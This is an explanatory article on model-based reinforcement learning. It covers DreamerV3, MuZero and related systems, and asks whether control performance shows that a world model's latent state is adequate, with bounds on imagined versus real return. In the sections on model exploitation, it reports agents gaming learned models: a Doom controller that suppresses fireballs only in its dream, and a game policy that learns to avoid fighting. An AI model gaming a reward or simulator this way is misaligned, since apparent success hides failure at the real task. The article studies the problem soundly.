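# Judging a World Model's Latent State by Control Performance: What Policy Improvement in Imagination Shows

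## How a policy is trained inside a learned model

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment changes under an agent's actions. Many world models compress everything the agent has observed so far into a vector or code, called the latent state ("the latent" for short), and predict how that code changes from one moment to the next. An agent can then practise by trying out actions inside the model before it acts in the real environment. Researchers don't design the latent by hand and often can't read it, so they need another way to tell whether it is good. One proposal is to measure how well an agent acts after training on it. This proposal uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples.

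### States, rewards and values

In the Cart Pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right along a track and tries to keep a pole hinged to the cart from falling over. Researchers often use this task as a first test of a new method.

The environment's state is whatever determines what happens next. For the pole, four numbers are enough: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing. An observation is what the agent receives, and it may contain less information than the state. A single camera image shows where the cart is and how far the pole leans, but not how fast either is moving. The agent has to combine several images to work out the speeds, which is one reason a latent summarises a history and not just the latest frame. An action here is a push left or right. The reward is a number the environment returns after each step, in this case 1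 while the pole stays up. Control means choosing actions to earn reward.

Agents usually care about reward over a long stretch of time. The return adds up all future rewards and shrinks each one according to how far off it lies:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.997$, the return is about 333 if the pole never falls and about 46 if it falls after 50 steps. A reward roughly 230 steps in the future counts half as much as an immediate one.

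A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a mapping from the history of observations and actions to a probability for each possible action. A value function gives the expected return from a given state under a policy. Two states can earn the same reward but have different values. For example, a steady, upright pole and a pole already toppling both earn a reward of 1 at this instant, but under a competent policy the steady pole has a value of about 333 and the toppling one perhaps 10. The value of a state equals the expected reward now plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. A learner can therefore use its estimate for the next state to improve its estimate for the current one, which is called bootstrapping or temporal-difference learning.

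Model-free methods learn policies and values directly from real experience, and can need a lot of it. Model-based methods also learn to predict the environment and use the predictions. Combining the two goes back at least to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1991, in which an agent alternates between acting, learning a model from what happened, and learning from experience that the model generates. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) notes that Dyna feeds this generated experience into an ordinary learning algorithm alongside real data, while the later Dreamer family computes its policy from generated data only.

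### The DreamerV3 loop

DreamerV3 is the best-known system of this kind. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and *Nature* published a later version of the paper as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). DreamerV3 has three neural networks: a world model, a critic that estimates values, and an actor, which is the policy.

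The loop begins with encoding. At each time step the world model keeps a recurrent state $h_t$, a running memory, and a code $z_t$ for the current observation $x_t$. The two together form the latent:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The memory $h_t$ depends on the previous latent and the previous action $a_{t-1}$; the code depends on the memory and the new image. For the pole, information about speed can accumulate in $h_t$. The codes are discrete, drawn from a set of categories, and the encoder outputs a probability for each category.

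The next step is to learn the latent dynamics, the function that predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. A second network predicts the code from memory alone, $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$, without the image. Training brings this prediction and the encoder's output closer together by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. DreamerV3 applies this divergence twice. The first term adjusts the prediction while holding the encoder's output fixed. The second, at a tenth of the weight, adjusts the encoder while holding the prediction fixed, so that the encoder gradually produces codes that are easier to predict.

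An encoder could satisfy the pressure to make the latent predictable by giving every image the same code, but that code would carry no information about the image. DreamerV3 guards against this in two ways. It switches off the agreement terms once the disagreement falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), and it trains the latent to support reconstructing the image and predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent, and found that performance depends mainly on reconstruction. DreamerV3's latent is therefore largely a summary of what the camera shows, and reward has less influence on it.

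The system uses the learned model to generate imagined rollouts, which are sequences of latents, actions and predicted rewards produced without contact with the environment. Each rollout starts from the latent of a real, stored observation. At each of 16 steps, the actor picks an action, the memory updates, the dynamics network predicts the next code, and the reward network predicts a reward. The rollout receives no new images, and the system does not need to generate any because the actor and critic work directly on latents.

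Imagined rollouts last sixteen steps, which is short for a task like balancing a pole, so the critic estimates the rewards that come later. It learns to predict the imagined return, which is the discounted sum of rewards that the policy earns inside the model. Each training target adds up predicted rewards and then uses the critic's own estimate for what follows. The number of rewards included can range from one to all those in the rollout, and DreamerV3 averages over these options, working backwards from the last step. It also trains the critic, with a lower weight, on stored trajectories with their real rewards, so the value estimates are based partly on data from the environment.

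Training then makes the actor more likely to repeat an imagined action in the same latent state if the return was higher than the critic predicted, and less likely if it was lower. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor from settling too early on one behavior.

Finally, the agent acts by encoding real observations and sampling actions directly from the actor, with no lookahead. It stores the resulting experience in a replay buffer, which supplies data for the next round of training. In practice, all these steps run concurrently. Alternating between collecting data and updating the model and policy is often called Dyna-style training. It matters because an untrained policy collects poor data. A random policy drops the pole within seconds, and a model trained only on falling poles has little basis for predicting a long balancing act. A slightly better policy produces better data, which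 produce a better model. The alternation also means that the model and policy develop together, each fitted to the other.

DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a learned model, outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-made curriculum.

The alternation is optional. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes an earlier design by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that trains the encoder, the dynamics and the policy in sequence, freezing each part once it is trained. More recently, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) presented Dreamer 4, which obtained diamonds in Minecraft after training only on a fixed set of recorded data.

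### Three other designs

Other systems also act by way of a latent, but they train it on different signals and use it differently.

| System | Signals that shape the latent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Image reconstruction, reward, episode end, predictability of the next code | Policy trained on imagined rollouts |
| MuZero | Reward, value, the choices made by search | Tree search in the model |
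| TD-MPC2 | Next latent, reward, value | Sampled action sequences, with a learned value at the end |
| LeWorldModel | Next latent, plus a penalty that keeps latents spread out | Sampled action sequences, scored by distance to a goal |

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games and Atari video games. MuZero has three functions. The first encodes past observations into a latent, the second takes a latent and an action and returns a reward and the next latent, and the third predicts a value and a policy from any latent. To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search from the current latent, using 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The search explores many action sequences and spends more simulations on promising branches. It usually picks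 better moves than the policy alone, so its choices become the policy's training target. During training, the model runs forward five steps along actions the agent actually took. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the recorded reward, the predicted value with a bootstrapped return, and the predicted policy with the search result.

That is the entire loss, apart from a standard penalty on large weights. MuZero never reconstructs an image, and no term requires the latent it predicts for the next step to match the one it would get by encoding the next observation. The aim is a model that gives the right values, a property known as value equivalence. If the wallpaper behind the cart has no bearing on reward, keeping it in the latent does not lower the loss.

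TD-MPC2 sits between DreamerV3 and MuZero. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, also dropped the decoder, but they did require the predicted next latent to match the encoded one, along with predictions of reward and value. The system has a policy network too, which trains separately: its gradients change the policy and leave the latent alone. At each decision TD-MPC2 samples many short action sequences, some of them proposed by the policy, and runs each one through the latent dynamics. It scores a sequence of length $H$ by

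$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \hat r_h + \gamma^H \hat Q(z_H, a_H),$$

that is, the predicted rewards along the way plus a learned estimate $\hat Q$ of everything after. It shifts its sampling towards the high scorers, repeats this a few times, executes the first action and plans again. Hansen and colleagues ran it on 104 continuous-control tasks with one set of hyperparameters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for such tasks as of the mid-2020s, while counting robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems.

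*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model without any reward, using recorded images and actions. The loss has two terms. The first is the squared distance between the predicted next latent and the encoded one. As in DreamerV3, an encoder that maps everything to a single point would drive this term to zero, a failure known as collapse. The second term prevents collapse by pushing the latents towards a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with equal spread in every direction. To do this, the method projects a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any projection that does not look like a bell curve.

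The task is specified only at planning time. A user supplies an image of the goal, such as a pole upright with the cart in the middle, and the encoder turns it into a goal latent. A planner then searches for the actions whose predicted final latent lies closest to the goal latent, executes the first few and replans. Because there is no value function or policy, the planner uses the distance between latents as a proxy for progress on the task. On Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block into position, this approach beat the nearest comparable method by 18% in success rate. It did worse than its rivals on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that this environment has too little variety for its latents to fill the high-dimensional normal distribution that the penalty pushes them toward. A later system in the same line, *LeWAM* (2026), trains next-latent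 prediction and action generation together, so a control signal again shapes the latent.

### Probes and unreadable latents

A probe is a small predictor trained to read a specific quantity, such as an object's position, from a frozen latent (one whose encoder no longer changes). To probe for the pole's angle, a researcher records several thousand latents with the true angle at each moment, fits the probe on some of them and measures its error on the rest. The method became popular in research on language models, where the quantity is usually a linguistic property (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, which can only take a weighted sum of the latent's coordinates. The choice of probe affects the result. When Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel for the angle of the block in Push-T,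 the correlation between predicted and true angles was 0.90 for a linear probe and 0.99 for a small neural network. Both probes used the same latent, so the latent contains the angle even though a weighted sum recovers it less well.

A policy can use a latent that people can't read, because it learns its own way of reading it. For example, a latent might have one coordinate for a pole's angle and another for its speed. If the whole space is rotated so that every coordinate mixes the two, and the networks that take the latent as input are adjusted to undo the rotation, every prediction and action stays the same, but no single coordinate is meaningful to a person. Training often doesn't favor the readable version. LeWorldModel's loss is the same for both, since rotation changes neither distances nor a bell curve with equal spread in all directions. A latent may also merge states that call for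 the same action, or split one state in two, and Zhu notes that latents and environment states need not correspond one to one. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero's latent has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". The policy only needs to be able to tell apart the latents of situations that call for different actions, which is why some researchers would judge a latent by the control it supports. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, instead proposes judging each latent by the function its designers built it to serve.

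## The argument from control performance to the latent state

Kim argues that if a Dreamer system's imagined rollouts supply training signals that improve behavior, then its latent state "has captured behaviorally relevant structure". The latent state need not be transparent to a person or divide into separate causal factors, Kim adds. Kim's working criterion for a world model is therefore whether its learned latent dynamics help an agent act.

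### Why judge a latent by control

Control performance tests a model built for control on the job it was designed to do, and such a model can score well on other measures while doing that job badly. For example, in a robot task from *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), the world model generated a video of an arm lifting a cup and pouring it out. When a physics simulator ran the same actions from a matching start, the cup and its contents stayed in place. A policy trained on this video would learn from an event that those actions don't cause. The paper therefore scores world models partly by how well a policy performs after training on their output.

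Numerical accuracy can also mislead. *GroundedDream* (2026) notes that low error at each step does not guarantee that a model ranks policies correctly, because the ranking depends on whether whole attempts succeed. Robotics surveys now also recommend testing models by use. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends judging learned environments by whether they rank policies correctly and support real-world improvement, not only by visual quality. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark, WorldArena, that scores models on their usefulness for decisions as well as the visual quality of their predictions.

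A control test also needs no human labels for the latent. To train a probe for a pole's angle, someone must first decide that the angle is worth looking for and then supply the true angles. Choosing what to look for is easy for a pole, but nobody has a complete list of the quantities that a good latent for Minecraft should contain. A control test doesn't require such a list, and a latent can do well on it even if it stores the right information in a form no one anticipated. Kim also considers the control test stronger than probing.

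The test needs a reward, which people usually choose. For Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks and took the rewards from events already recorded in the Minecraft data. Evaluating a policy trained in imagination also requires real or held-out interaction, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

### The argument in premises

Kim states the argument in two sentences. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

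1. The policy learned from rollouts that the world model generated.
2. The policy's real return, the discounted reward it earns in the environment, rose.
3. The real return would not have risen if the latent had dropped the distinctions that the task needs.
4. Therefore, the latent keeps those distinctions.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 helps make premise 3 believable because it links the gain to the model. In a Dreamer system, the policy trains on imagined latents and later acts on latents encoded from real observations. If the policy had learned from real experience instead, a gain might still be evidence about the encoder, but not about the imagined futures.

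Some open questions about control tests affect particular premises. Premise 1 is in doubt when a model and a policy have trained together, since the model might not help any other policy. Premise 2 depends on whether gains inside the model carry over to the environment, and premise 3 depends on which distinctions a task requires. Other questions concern what we can conclude beyond line 4: whether successful agents must predict accurately, what probes add, and whether behavior can reveal causal structure.

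DreamerV3 only partly satisfies premise 1. Its critic also trains on real trajectories, at 0.3 times the weight of imagined ones, so some of the improvement may come from real rewards that reach the actor through the critic.

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, hypothesise that the benefit of model-based training lies in the representation it produces and not in the model itself. Their agent, MR.Q, trains its encoder much as a world model would, by predicting the next latent, the reward and the end of the episode. It then learns its policy and values from real experience, with no planning or simulated trajectories. With one set of hyperparameters, it was competitive with both specialised and general-purpose methods across 118 environments. If they are right, a Dreamer agent's success is better evidence for its encoder than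 for its latent dynamics. Their result shows that an agent can do well without rollouts, but not that the rollouts in DreamerV3 contribute nothing.

Dreamer 4 isolates the effect of training in imagination more cleanly. Hafner and colleagues first trained its world model on recorded human play, then added a policy that imitated the players. Next they froze the main network and trained only the policy and value outputs on imagined rollouts, without contact with the game. When tested in real Minecraft, the agent had higher success rates after this last stage than before it, with larger gains on harder items, and it also reached items faster. The final agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%. Premises 1 and 2 both hold because the two versions of the agent differ only in the training inside the model.

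Researchers have to check premise 2 outside the model. *GroundedDream* ran several versions of a robot policy in world models and in a simulator, from matching starting states. Two of the world models consistently overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, so good and bad policies looked more alike than they were. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* describes a more serious danger. Training searches for whatever earns reward in the model, so a policy can learn to exploit the model's errors.

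### Why the third premise carries the weight

Premises 1 and 2 describe an experiment that took place, so training records and test scores can settle them. Premise 3 is about what would happen if the same agent trained with a worse latent, which researchers usually don't test. It is also easy to find cases where this premise is false.

Suppose a latent for Cart Pole keeps the pole's angle and both speeds but loses the cart's position. Before training in imagination, the policy drops the pole after 50 steps. Afterwards, it balances the pole well but can't tell when the cart is close to the end of the track, so after 200 steps the cart runs off the end and the episode stops. With a discount of 0.997, training in imagination has more than tripled the policy's real return, from about 46 to about 151, even though the latent lacks information that a good controller needs.

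Kim's own wording survives this example, because the latent did capture some behaviorally relevant structure. What it lacks is control sufficiency, which means keeping every distinction needed to choose good actions for the task. Kim expresses this as a condition on $Q^*$, the best expected return available after taking action $a$:

$$Q^*(\text{history}, a) \approx Q^*(\text{latent}, a)$$

The latent that omits the cart's position violates the condition. A cart in the middle of the track and a cart at its right edge can have the same latent, but a push to the right is harmless in the middle and ends the episode at the edge. An improvement shows that the latent keeps some useful distinctions, but it is far from enough to show that the latent keeps all of them.

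On some tasks an agent can earn a good return without observing anything. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) built controllers that move each joint in a fixed rhythm, regardless of what the robot is doing. They tuned about a dozen numbers per controller, using only the total reward of each episode. On five standard simulated walking, hopping and swimming tasks, these controllers did about as well as PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, but worse than SAC, a stronger one. In a simulation of a cat-sized, four-legged robot, the fixed-rhythm controller reached 0.55 metres per second and SAC reached 0.81.

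If a policy trained in imagination makes this robot walk at 0.5 metres per second, its speed is no evidence that the latent contains the robot's posture, because a latent that recorded only elapsed time could support the same walking rhythm.

Line 4 states that the latent keeps the distinctions, but not that training put them there. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) describes agents that play Atari games through an image encoder whose random weights never change. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, all five agents finished between +16 and +20, though they learned slowly. Their average score took at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach zero as that of an agent with a trained encoder. These agents have no world model, so the result concerns encoding only, but the random encoder evidently preserved enough about the ball and the paddles for expert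 play. Crediting a latent's training for a good score therefore requires a comparison with a random encoder.

### Four conclusions from one improvement

People can draw four different conclusions from the same rise in return. The table lists them for Cart Pole, from the most modest to the most ambitious.

| Conclusion | What it means for Cart Pole | How it can be false although the return rose |
|---|---|---|
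| The latent helped this policy on this task | Practice in imagination made this controller balance the pole for longer | Real rewards, reaching the policy through the critic, did the work |
| The latent keeps value-relevant distinctions over many policies | Situations with different values get different latents, for cautious and reckless controllers alike | The latent omits the cart's position, which hardly matters to a controller that stays in the middle |
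| The latent dynamics match the environment | Predicting forward in the latent gives the same result as letting the cart move and then encoding, with no state information lost | The latent omits a ball rolling in the background, which never affects the reward |
| The latent's parts are interpretable or causal | One part stands for the angle, and editing it changes the predictions as tilting the real pole would | Every coordinate mixes angle and speed |

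Line 4 of Kim's argument lies between the top two rows. It goes beyond the help one policy received, but covers only the distinctions one task needs. Kim acknowledges that a latent shaped by reward may lack information needed for transfer to another task.

Hafner and colleagues have good evidence that practice in Dreamer 4's world model improved the policy, even though they describe the model as "far from a full clone of the game". It has a context of 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time.

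The conclusion in each row does not necessarily include the one above it. Rotating a latent can make its coordinates unreadable while its dynamics stay faithful. A latent could also have one coordinate that cleanly encodes the pole's angle and still predict the next angle badly. Causal claims are harder to support because, as Kim notes, a model trained only on observed events may not correctly predict what would follow from a different action.

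### How much a pass should count

Certifying a latent by a control test means treating a pass as good evidence that the latent is adequate, which here means control-sufficient. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two requirements for such evidence. The hypothesis must agree with the data, and there must be a high probability that it would not have passed so well if it were false. For a latent, a rise in real return meets the first requirement. The second is a graded version of premise 3, that an inadequate latent would *probably* have failed.

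*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the idea to learned systems. Its hypothesis is that an algorithm predicts what its designers intended, and it builds a test that the algorithm will probably fail if the hypothesis is false.

An example shows how much the second requirement matters. Suppose that half of 1,000 latents are adequate and that 90% of the adequate ones pass a control test, giving 450 passes. If 60% of the inadequate latents also pass, they add another 300. A latent that passes is then adequate with probability 450/750, or 0.60, which is only slightly above the initial 0.50. If only 5% of the inadequate latents pass, they add 25, and the probability rises to 450/475, or about 0.95. The adequate latents pass at the same rate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often the inadequate ones fail.

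Repeating a lax test is a poor substitute for a strict one. Each lax pass multiplies the odds of adequacy by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while a strict pass multiplies them by 18. About seven lax passes would match one strict pass if the tests were independent, but benchmarks often aren't. A latent state that passes one walking task because a fixed rhythm is enough may well pass the next for the same reason.

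These probabilities are an illustration. Mayo's own measure, severity, describes how well a test has probed a claim rather than how probable the claim is, and a claim can be probable without having been well tested. If 90% of the latents were adequate to begin with, passing the lax test would raise the probability that a latent is adequate only from 0.90 to 0.93.

Nobody knows what share of inadequate latents would pass. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) calls this a serious difficulty for Mayo's account in general, because the account gives no general way to compute the probability of the data when the hypothesis is false. For latents, researchers can at least estimate this share by building bad ones on purpose. They could remove the cart's position, or keep only the elapsed time, then train a policy with each damaged latent and count how many pass. The estimate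 would cover only the kinds of damage they tried.

Mayo also warns against treating the refutation of one rival hypothesis as strong support for another. Seeing one white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it hardly shows that 90% of swans are white. Similarly, a latent state that supports better control than a random encoder's may still lack the cart's position.

The pass mark and the task both affect how severe the test is. In the simulation of the four-legged robot, a controller that observes nothing would pass at a mark of 0.5 metres per second but fail at 0.7. In Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues found that an older agent, which rarely got further than making sticks, sometimes picked up iron from loot chests or after a monster exploded. Having some iron is therefore weak evidence of knowing how to mine it. Finding a diamond takes an experienced human about 20 minutes,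 or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and is much less likely to happen by luck.

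## Improvement inside the model and improvement in the real environment

Training in imagination changes a policy to raise its imagined return, so when training works, imagined return rises whether or not the model is right. Suppose a learned model of Cart Pole wrongly predicts that three quick pushes to the left leave the pole frozen upright. A policy that learns to make these pushes earns close to the maximum imagined return of 333, but on the real cart the same pushes knock the pole over. Researchers use the term model exploitation for cases where a policy earns a high imagined return by using the model's errors. A rise in imagined return therefore shows only that the training algorithm found reward in the model. Whether real return also rises depends on how large the model's errors are and where they occur.

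### The Doom agent that trained in its own dream

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, reported an early case from the video game Doom, using a scenario where monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the agent has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750.

They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained an encoder to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network then learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent was about to die. The controller, with only 1,088 parameters, trained entirely inside this model. An evolutionary algorithm tried many variants and favored those that survived longest.

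In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the learned model from shooting. If a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. They add that the controller reads the model's hidden state, which makes it easier to steer the model into errors that favor the controller. DreamerV3's actor has similar access to its own model's hidden state.

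Their remedy was to add randomness to the model's predictions. The network outputs a probability distribution over the next code, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the model samples from it. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested each controller in the real game.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
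| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the model is almost deterministic and its monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does. The controller trained at that temperature got a nearly perfect score in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. The controller trained at 1.15 scored less than half as much in the model but solved the real task.

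The five imagined scores come from five versions of the model, and the noisier versions are harder to play, so the table doesn't compare five policies in one model. Even so, the controller with the highest imagined score did worst in the real game. Adding noise helped, but Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find out how much to add.

### A collapse that was invisible from inside the model

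In a more recent experiment, reported in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) looked for warning signs inside the model and found none. Kieto trained a policy to play a battle game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The policy learned only inside a world model, in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, and Kieto tested it in real games after every update. This world model predicts the full game state and has no learned code for observations, so the result is evidence about learned dynamics, not about encoders.

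The policy repeatedly improved until it won about 30 of 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. Kieto compared these wins with several quantities measured inside the model, including imagined reward, imagined deaths and the randomness of the policy. In the run analysed, none of these had a correlation with real wins stronger than 0.37 in either direction, but the numbers of kills and deaths in real games correlated with real wins at 0.84 and 0.82. The policy was learning to stop fighting because the model gave too much reward for safe ways of gaining experience and the reward included a penalty for dying.

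The model predicted about the right number of falling towers on its training data, but 1.79 times too many on the policy's own games. Kieto then retrained the model continuously on the policy's newest games, removed the penalty for dying, and penalised the policy for diverging from whichever earlier version had done best in real games. The final policy won 70.2% of 600 real games.

To isolate the model's contribution, Kieto froze the old and retrained models and used the same procedure to train the same policy further in each. The policy's win rate in the real environment started at 53%. It fell to 49.0% after training in the old model and rose to 58.2% after training in the retrained one.

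The evidence is limited because the main runs used one random seed each and the policy faced a single opponent. The policy also won from only one side of the map, although that opponent never wins from the other side when it plays itself.

### Almost every imperfect model reverses some ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if some policy earns more than another in the environment but less in the model. The paper proves that, over a rich set of policies, a model either ranks all of them exactly as the environment does or reverses the order of at least one pair. The only exception is a model in which every policy earns the same.

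The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some small change raises real return and lowers imagined return, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. Ruling this out would require the two returns to rise and fall together everywhere, and the model would then rank all policies correctly. The result also holds when the set contains only nearly optimal policies, so better training doesn't avoid it.

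The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't establish how large the reversals are. The size of the possible error is what matters in practice, since a model that wrongly ranks one policy above another by a thousandth of a point is exploitable by this definition but does little harm.

### How far imagined and real return can differ

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far the two returns can differ. Suppose that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the model's rewards are exact. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the model's predicted distribution over next states is within $e$ of the true one in total variation, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With $e = 0.01$, the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at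 each step.

Let $V$ and $\hat V$ be the values of one policy in the environment and in the model, and let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between them at any state. Each value equals the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. The rewards cancel when we subtract. Writing $P$ for the real transition probabilities and $\hat P$ for the model's, this leaves

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V - \hat V].$$

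The first term is the cost of a wrong prediction at this step. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so misplacing a share $e$ of the probability changes the expected value by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The second term carries over the gap at the next state, which is at most $\Delta$. Therefore

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

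The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$, often called the effective horizon, enters twice because a longer horizon increases both the amount of future reward that each wrong prediction can affect and the number of steps at which the model can make errors.

Measuring an improvement means comparing two policies, and the model's estimate for each can be off by as much as the bound. In the worst case, the estimate is too high for the new policy and too low for the old one, so an imagined gain is sure to be real only if it exceeds twice the bound.

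With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound is 0.9 and the maximum return is 10, so any imagined gain above 1.8 guarantees some real gain. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same model error, the bound is 99 and the maximum return is 100. An imagined gain would then have to exceed 198 to guarantee a real one, and no gain can be that large.

The standard bound is partly to blame, because it overcounts. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step without limit. By that count, a 1% error per step makes the whole prediction wrong after 100 steps. In fact the real and predicted distributions must still overlap by at least $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Counting the overlap gives an exact bound:

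$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}.$$

| With $e = 0.01$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum return | 10 | 100 |
| Largest gap, standard bound | 0.90 | 99 |
| Largest gap, exact bound | 0.83 | 49.7 |
| Imagined gain needed, using the exact bound | above 1.65 | above 99.5 |

For the longer horizon, the exact bound still guarantees almost nothing. Lobel and Parr give a two-state example that reaches this bound, so no better bound exists under these assumptions. In a version of that example, the real pole has a 1% chance of falling permanently at each step, while the model's pole never falls. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the imagined return is 100 and the real return is about 50.

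Errors in predicted reward matter less than transition errors. If each predicted reward is also off by up to 0.01, the standard bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ grows by at most 1, compared with 99 from the transition error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same comparison and notes that the loss from transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon.

These are worst cases, so an imagined gain that is too small to certify may still be real. At DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, certifying an imagined gain of 105 points would require the model to misplace less than about 0.05% of the probability at every state, yet DreamerV3's policies do well in real environments.

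Total variation is also a poor measure for a task like Cart Pole, where the motion is continuous and predictable. If the model predicts the pole's angle a thousandth of a degree too high, it puts all its probability on a slightly wrong state, and the total variation is 1, the largest possible. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) instead uses the Wasserstein distance for continuous states. This distance also depends on how far the probability has to move, so it is small when the error in the angle is small.

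This kind of bound assumes that similar states have similar values. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives one for deterministic environments, but it holds only if small differences between states don't grow too fast. With a discount factor of 0.997, they can grow by at most about 0.3% per step. Small differences between the states of a tilting pole easily grow faster than that.

### Errors on the states the new policy reaches

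The derivation above assumed a small error at every state and action, which is stricter than necessary and impossible to check in a large environment. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions a policy visits inside the model, so errors elsewhere don't count.

However, the states that matter are the ones the new policy visits, and the training data came from earlier policies. In Cart Pole, recordings of an early policy that drops the pole after 50 steps mostly show the cart near the middle of the track. A policy that balances the pole for 200 steps may reach the end of the track, where there is hardly any training data.

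Dann and colleagues express this with a coverage constant. If no state-action pair is more than 20 times as frequent under the new policy as in the data, the average error under that policy is at most 20 times the error on the data. An error of 0.001 on the data could become 0.02. If the policy reaches a situation that the data never contain, no constant is large enough, so there is no guarantee.

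Dann and colleagues also ran an experiment on data coverage. For each of four simulated control tasks, they trained a world model on a million steps of real interaction, froze it, and trained a policy from scratch inside it. When a reward-seeking policy had collected the data, the new policies failed in the real environment on three of the four tasks. When the data came from a policy rewarded for finding the model's errors, the new policies came close to the best possible return on all four. The experiment also changed how the model was trained, so better coverage may not explain the whole difference.

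Another approach limits how far the policy can travel inside the model. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start from an inequality of the form

$$\text{real return} \ge \text{imagined return} - C.$$

The penalty $C$ grows with the model's error on the existing data and with how much the policy has changed since those data were collected. It also grows with the square of the effective horizon, as in the simulation lemma. Starting each imagined rollout from a real, stored state and running the model for only $k$ steps can reduce the penalty, because errors then have little time to build up and the policy can't move far from the data.

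Janner and colleagues' bound is tightest at a rollout length of $k = 0$, which means not using the model at all. The bound assumes worst-case model error on unfamiliar states, so they measured how the error actually grows as the policy changes. They found that it grows more slowly when the model has more training data. A bound that uses this measured growth can be tightest for rollouts of one or more steps.

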